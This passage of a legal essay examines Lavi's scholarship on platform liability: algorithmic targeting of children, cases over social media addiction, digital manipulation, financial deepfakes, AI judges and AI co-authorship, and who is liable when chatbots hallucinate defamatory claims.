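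The remaining objection rests on the First Amendment. Lavi says that children would remain free to look for whatever they like. She regards targeting as a business practice, not speech. If courts treat it as speech, she would give it the weaker protection of commercial speech, under which a narrowly tailored restriction can survive if it serves a substantial public interest. Supporters of Netflix argued in *Herndon* that the Constitution also protects promoting a work to people who might "especially want to see" it. Goldman, opposing a California children's privacy law, has argued that age checks deter adults as well as minors from lawful sites. Lavi answers that her proposal requires an age check only for recommendations, which is a real improvement on a law that closes the whole site to anyone without identification.

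Her ban is still hard to describe as narrowly tailored, because it covers all recommendations and so blocks a great deal of harmless material to stop some that is dangerous. A court may strike down a ban on only harmful recommendations for discriminating by content, so I think Lavi's broad version was the better choice constitutionally. But it is harder to defend to parents whose children learn from recommendations.

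### *Anderson v. TikTok* and the design cases

Nylah Anderson died at ten after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", a dare to choke oneself that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. A federal court dismissed her mother's suit in 2022 under Section 230, and Lavi criticised that decision in *Targeting Children*. In August 2024, after the article had appeared, the Third Circuit revived the case, reasoning that Section 230 did not apply because TikTok's selection of videos for Nylah was the company's own expression. The court added that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching, a distinction very close to the one Lavi draws between hosting and targeting.

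The Third Circuit's reasoning still poses a problem for Lavi, who had argued that targeting is not speech at all. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had said that July that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards. If targeting is the company's speech, plaintiffs can get past Section 230 but then face a First Amendment defence. A New York appeals court reached this conclusion in July 2025, when it voted three to two to dismiss suits against social media companies over the racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. *Moody* does not entirely rule out Lavi's argument, because the Court expressly did not decide how to treat algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour.

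Other courts have not followed *Anderson*. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm helped radicalise the gunman who attacked a Black church in Charleston. Legislation has come closer to Lavi's proposal. A 2024 California law restricts personalised "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents, and in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to block most of it at a preliminary stage.

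Plaintiffs have done best when they sued over features that work the same way whatever the posts are about. In 2023 a California judge, Carolyn Kuhl, allowed negligence claims against social media companies to proceed because they concerned the platforms' design, not the specific content the children had viewed. Lavi welcomed the ruling as a step towards direct liability. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a teenager's mental health and awarded $6 million. Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reported that jurors did not find Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, credible. The judge let the verdict stand, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, but both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).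 It was therefore premature for a campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) to treat this verdict and one in New Mexico the day before as the end of the industry's "free rein".

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, the largest sum so far, and to strengthen its protections for children. The agreement ended a trial and settled the claims of 47 states, as PBS News reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A payment that large gives companies the incentive to design safer products that Lavi wanted tort law to provide, but a settlement sets no precedent for families who sue later.

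These cases support her general claim that a platform can be negligent in its design, but they give less support to her ban on targeting. The plaintiffs in a trial of Meta and Snap that began in October 2026 complained of features such as endless scrolling, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*. A platform could stop personalising its recommendations and keep endless scrolling, or do the reverse. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported that Meta settled with the teenage plaintiff during the trial, so the jury did not decide her claim against the company.

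## Manipulation, chatbots and generative AI

Lavi would ban targeted recommendations to children, but she is far more cautious about restricting companies that use personal data to influence adults. In *Manipulating, Lying, and Engineering the Future* (2023), she accepts that advertisers have always tried to influence what people buy, but she thinks digital influence differs in scale, scope and depth because companies can record how people behave and tailor their approach to each person. She expects connected devices and virtual worlds to make the problem worse.

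In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They consider the loss of autonomy a deeper harm than the loss of money. Lavi shares their worry that companies treat people as instruments and lead them into choices that damage their own welfare.

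This worry is hard to turn into a rule. Suppose a gambling app detects that a user bets most heavily late at night after losing, and sends him a bonus offer at one in the morning. Most people would call that manipulative. But a supermarket that puts chocolate beside the till also exploits a weakness, and few people would want it prosecuted. Lavi rejects a general ban because manipulation takes so many forms that banning it could undermine free markets and even free speech. In *Privacy and Manipulation in the Digital Age* (2019), Tal Zarsky, who supervised her doctorate, had also given reasons for keeping legal intervention limited at best.

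### Lies, disclosure and stored data

Lavi instead proposes regulating lies and misrepresentations by "powerful commercial speakers", a term she takes from other scholars. These companies would have to avoid giving false information and disclose the context of their advertisements. Regulators would enforce both duties. Consumers could also claim compensation for infringement of their autonomy if a company lied or left out a required disclosure.

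That remedy would help buyers who were misled but lost no money. Israel already has a similar remedy. In 2011 its Supreme Court upheld damages for buyers of milk to which the dairy company Tnuva had secretly added silicone, although they had not shown that it made them ill. American federal courts are less receptive. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the US Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show concrete harm, and infringed autonomy alone probably would not qualify.

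The larger gap concerns the gambling app, which told no lies. For such cases, Lavi proposes limiting how long companies may keep data for commercial purposes, so that people are not tied to their past decisions. This would protect a man who gave up gambling three years ago, because the app would have to delete its records of his betting, but it would do much less for someone who lost money last night.

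In *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero more directly addresses chatbots that act as friends or partners, and would apply product liability law to them because their makers profit from users who become dependent. Such a chatbot can foster dependence without saying anything false about a product, so Lavi's rules on lies would not cover much of the harm. Her case for negligent-design liability in children's recommendation systems fits that harm better.

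Lavi maintains that her remedies promote free expression and do not conflict with the First Amendment. Her argument is strong where the remedies target lies, since American law does not protect false or misleading commercial speech. Disclosure requirements are more open to challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that companies report on the risks their services posed to children. Privacy World's *Constitutional Overreach of Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) quotes the court's view that forced disclosure of "even purely commercial information" triggers First Amendment scrutiny. But California had required companies to give an opinion about harm, which is harder to defend than a duty to state a fact, such as who paid for an advertisement.

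The strongest constitutional objection is to Lavi's time limits on storing and trading private data. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using pharmacy records for marketing, partly because it singled out marketers. Lavi's limits apply to data kept for commercial purposes, so they could fail for the same reason. *Marketplace of Ideas Privacy and the Digital Audience* defends the limits by arguing that judges should apply a less demanding test to the commercial use of data than to pure speech. That argument would be more persuasive if every organisation holding such data had to meet the same deadline.

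### Deepfakes in financial markets

Generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound in response to a prompt, lets people who are not powerful speakers create convincing lies. Lavi's most recent article on the subject, *Seeing is Believing?* (2026), written with Hadar Jabotinsky, deals with deepfakes in financial markets. A deepfake is realistic audio or video of something that never happened. Their opening example is an imitation of the investor Warren Buffett that they think could have fooled his own family.

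Jabotinsky and Lavi distinguish between deepfakes posted on social media and deepfakes aimed at a particular victim. One example of a social media deepfake is a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which spread on Twitter in May 2023. Share prices fell briefly, and Fortune (2023) suggested that this could be the first time generative AI had demonstrably affected financial markets. Targeted deepfakes include the theft of $243,000 using a clone of a chief executive's voice, an example in Bateman (2020), *Get Ready for Deepfakes to be Used in Financial Scams*.

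They propose better content moderation for social media, balanced against free speech. For targeted scams, they want new security standards and ways to verify who is speaking. They argue that existing legislative efforts are badly suited to these scams; rules on what a social network must delete, for instance, don't cover phone calls.

This distinction is more practical than Lavi's 2016 one between close and distant users, because a court can easily tell a public post from a private call. It also suggests a simple precaution, since an employee can defeat even a perfect imitation by hanging up and calling the chief executive back on a known number. Lavi's argument from the "Jenin, Jenin" case, that responsibility should fall on whoever can most easily prevent the harm, would often put the burden on the company making the payment. A frightened parent who hears a child's voice asking for money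 is less likely to hang up and check, and in that case a bank could do more by delaying unusual transfers.

Moderation that relied on complaints would have been too slow for the Pentagon picture because the selloff ended so quickly. Lavi's 2021 proposal to slow the spread of falsehoods suits this case better, but a network that delays unconfirmed reports of an explosion will also delay true ones.

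The two categories overlap in investment fraud. Lui and Miglionico's *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams* discusses fraudsters who advertise on networks such as Facebook and Instagram. The advertisement is a social media deepfake, but it leads to a scam against an individual, and the network may have been paid to show it to that person. Lavi's earlier work would support stricter liability for selling and targeting such an advertisement than for hosting an ordinary post. This is an inference from her treatment of terrorism and political advertising, and she and Jabotinsky do not propose it for financial scams.

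Others put more of the cost on the companies behind the technology. In *Deepfake Liability*, Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) would hold the firms that develop and deploy the technology liable, since the people who make harmful deepfakes are hard to identify and usually cannot pay. Lui and Miglionico would divide liability among fraudsters, software developers and social networks, and would require the developers and networks to obtain a licence first. They point out that Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires networks to take proportionate measures against fraudulent content but does not make them directly liable to victims of scams.

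Developer liability is weakest when a fraudster uses freely downloadable software, because there may be no company to hold liable. Jabotinsky and Lavi's security standards would still work in that case, but they don't compensate victims, and someone whose bank followed all of them could still lose everything. Their proposal needs a rule about who bears that loss, which shared liability at least provides.

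### Judges, lawyers and co-authors

In *AI in the Courtroom*, Jabotinsky and Lavi accept AI as an aid to lawyers and judges. It can sort documents, analyse legal questions, predict judgments and help a judge assess risk at sentencing. They acknowledge that it could make legal services cheaper and bring them to more people. They think safeguards can somewhat reduce the problems of accuracy, transparency, accountability, discrimination and privacy.

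They still reject replacing litigators and judges, for reasons that don't depend on accuracy. They argue that automated justice treats the parties as means, undermines their dignity and weakens the legitimacy of the courts. They also argue that decisions based only on past statistics would stop the law from developing.

The *Eliasi* case is a fair test of that last argument. Israeli courts had previously treated solicitation narrowly, so a program that predicted the next judgment from earlier ones would probably have cleared Eliasi, as the magistrate did. But a language model can also write an argument for departing from precedent. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh argued that people should evaluate an AI judge by whether its opinions persuade them, not by how it produces them. He would be willing to accept an AI judge if evaluators who did not know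 whether a human or an AI had written the opinions found its reasoning as good as a human judge's.

The argument about development succeeds against a purely statistical judge, but not against every AI judge. Legitimacy is the better objection, because a judge exercises the power of the state and the public can ask who appointed her and how to remove her. That objection applies much less to litigators. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer may have to choose between software and no representation, and a ban on automated advocacy would not obviously protect his dignity.

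Jabotinsky and Lavi disclosed that they had used ChatGPT to check spelling and grammar in parts of that article. They had argued for such transparency a year earlier in *Can ChatGPT and the Like Be Your Co-Authors?* (2024). By then, some users were listing the chatbot as a co-author, and Springer Nature had announced that it would not allow this in its journals.

To decide who owns the text, they look first at the chatbot's terms of service, which form a contract with the user and can waive any rights in the output. If the terms are silent, they think it is time to consider giving rights to the AI or the company that designed it, but only when the chatbot has been more than an assisting tool. This would be a large change to American law, because a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The usual economic argument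 for copyright, that it rewards people for creating, is also weak for software, which will write whether or not anybody rewards it.

Their disclosure rule does not depend on who owns the text. They say that telling readers about AI assistance is compatible with the First Amendment and makes the marketplace of ideas more efficient. This is convincing for a scientific journal, where readers need to know how the authors worked, but less so for political pamphlets. Lavi defends anonymous speech partly because readers may judge an argument more fairly without knowing its source. A compulsory label could make them dismiss a sound argument because a chatbot helped to write it.

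### A chatbot that invents a crime

In their articles, Lavi and Jabotinsky do not work out who should pay when a chatbot defames someone, so applying Lavi's ideas to that case requires some inference. Suppose a prospective client asks a chatbot about the lawyer in her 2016 article, and it falsely replies that he was convicted of stealing from clients. No anonymous reader wrote the accusation, and nobody at the chatbot company saw it before the client did.

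If the chatbot had quoted a reader who called the lawyer a crook and named the site, the company would resemble the intermediaries Lavi has always studied. If it had turned the comment into a plain assertion that the lawyer was dishonest, her 2017 argument would apply, because the reader's abuse would have lost the context that helped people judge how seriously to take it. An invented conviction has no original speaker, so the company could only be liable directly, and Section 230 looks like a poor defence for the same reason.

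A chatbot is an unsuitable defendant because, as Tenzer notes in *Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, it is neither human nor a legal entity. Tenzer argues that victims can still succeed with claims against the people and companies that create AI systems or repeat their false statements.

Notice and takedown also works badly here. There may be no stored post to delete, and the same accusation can return in different words. The company could block every answer about the lawyer, but that would suppress true information and affect other people with his name. He may not learn of the accusation, because it appeared in a private conversation. Only one person read it, but she was about to hire him. She may also find a calm answer with an invented date more believable than an insult in a comment section, and that added credibility would count as greater harm in Lavi's 2016 scheme.

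American courts have so far given such victims little encouragement. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a response for a journalist stating that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The lawsuit had nothing to do with him, and the journalist checked the claim and did not publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because, as Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) explains, the journalist knew that ChatGPT might fabricate information. The court also found no proof of fault and no recoverable damages.

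Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, thinks these grounds are relatively conventional and that the case left important questions unresolved. The imaginary lawyer would have a better claim than Walters if the client believed the chatbot and hired someone else. In a real case of this kind, now under way in Minnesota, the solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that a Google tool falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices, and that customers then cancelled contracts. According to Quinn Emanuel, the company seeks over $100 million, and a federal court returned the case to state court in January 2026. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) found that no British court had yet decided a comparable claim.

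Companies usually warn users that their chatbots make mistakes, and *Walters* suggests that such warnings can help the companies in court. Tech Policy Press' *AI companies should be liable for the illegal conduct of AI chatbots* compares this to a carmaker warning drivers that its brakes sometimes fail and should not be relied on. The comparison is partly apt, because a user cannot learn from a general warning which sentence is false, but unlike a driver, she can check the answer before acting on it.

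In September 2025, a Hamburg court provisionally ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact is funded. German law allows such orders without proof of carelessness, so they are much easier to obtain than damages in the United States. Like the removal orders Lavi favours in "Jenin, Jenin", the German orders do not compensate the victim.

Volokh would make liability depend largely on notice. *Defamation by AI* (2026) draws on his approach and would place heightened liability on developers who have learned of a specific false output, while holding businesses that deploy chatbots liable if they were negligent in the circumstances. Notice is also central to Lavi's rules for posts, and requiring it spares companies from paying for errors they could not have known about. But the harm can occur before the company has notice, as when the lawyer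 loses a client before he complains.

Lyrissa Lidsky and Andrew Daves are more protective of developers. In *Inevitable Errors* (2025), they discuss defamatory hallucinations, false statements that language models invent, and argue that the law should leave AI "breathing space". The phrase comes from American free speech law, which protects some honest mistakes because fear of liability would silence people. Lavi complicates this argument in *Eternal Accountability?*, where she observes that AI entities can create and spread expression independently and that they challenge the traditional justifications for free speech. One of those justifications is respect for the speaker's autonomy, and a chatbot has no evident claim to that respect. A chatbot will not fear liability either, though the company's fear of it may lead the company to stop the chatbot from answering questions about people.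 The case for breathing space therefore rests mainly on what users would lose if that happened.

Users would lose little if companies had to take more care over accusations of crime than over ordinary biographical details. A system could check whether the source it cites supports the accusation, and withhold the claim if the source does not. This requirement would extend the duty of care Lavi proposes for the design of recommendation systems, although she has not set out such a duty for chatbots. Such a check might have helped Wolf River Electric, which alleges that the sources Google cited did not support the statement about the lawsuit.
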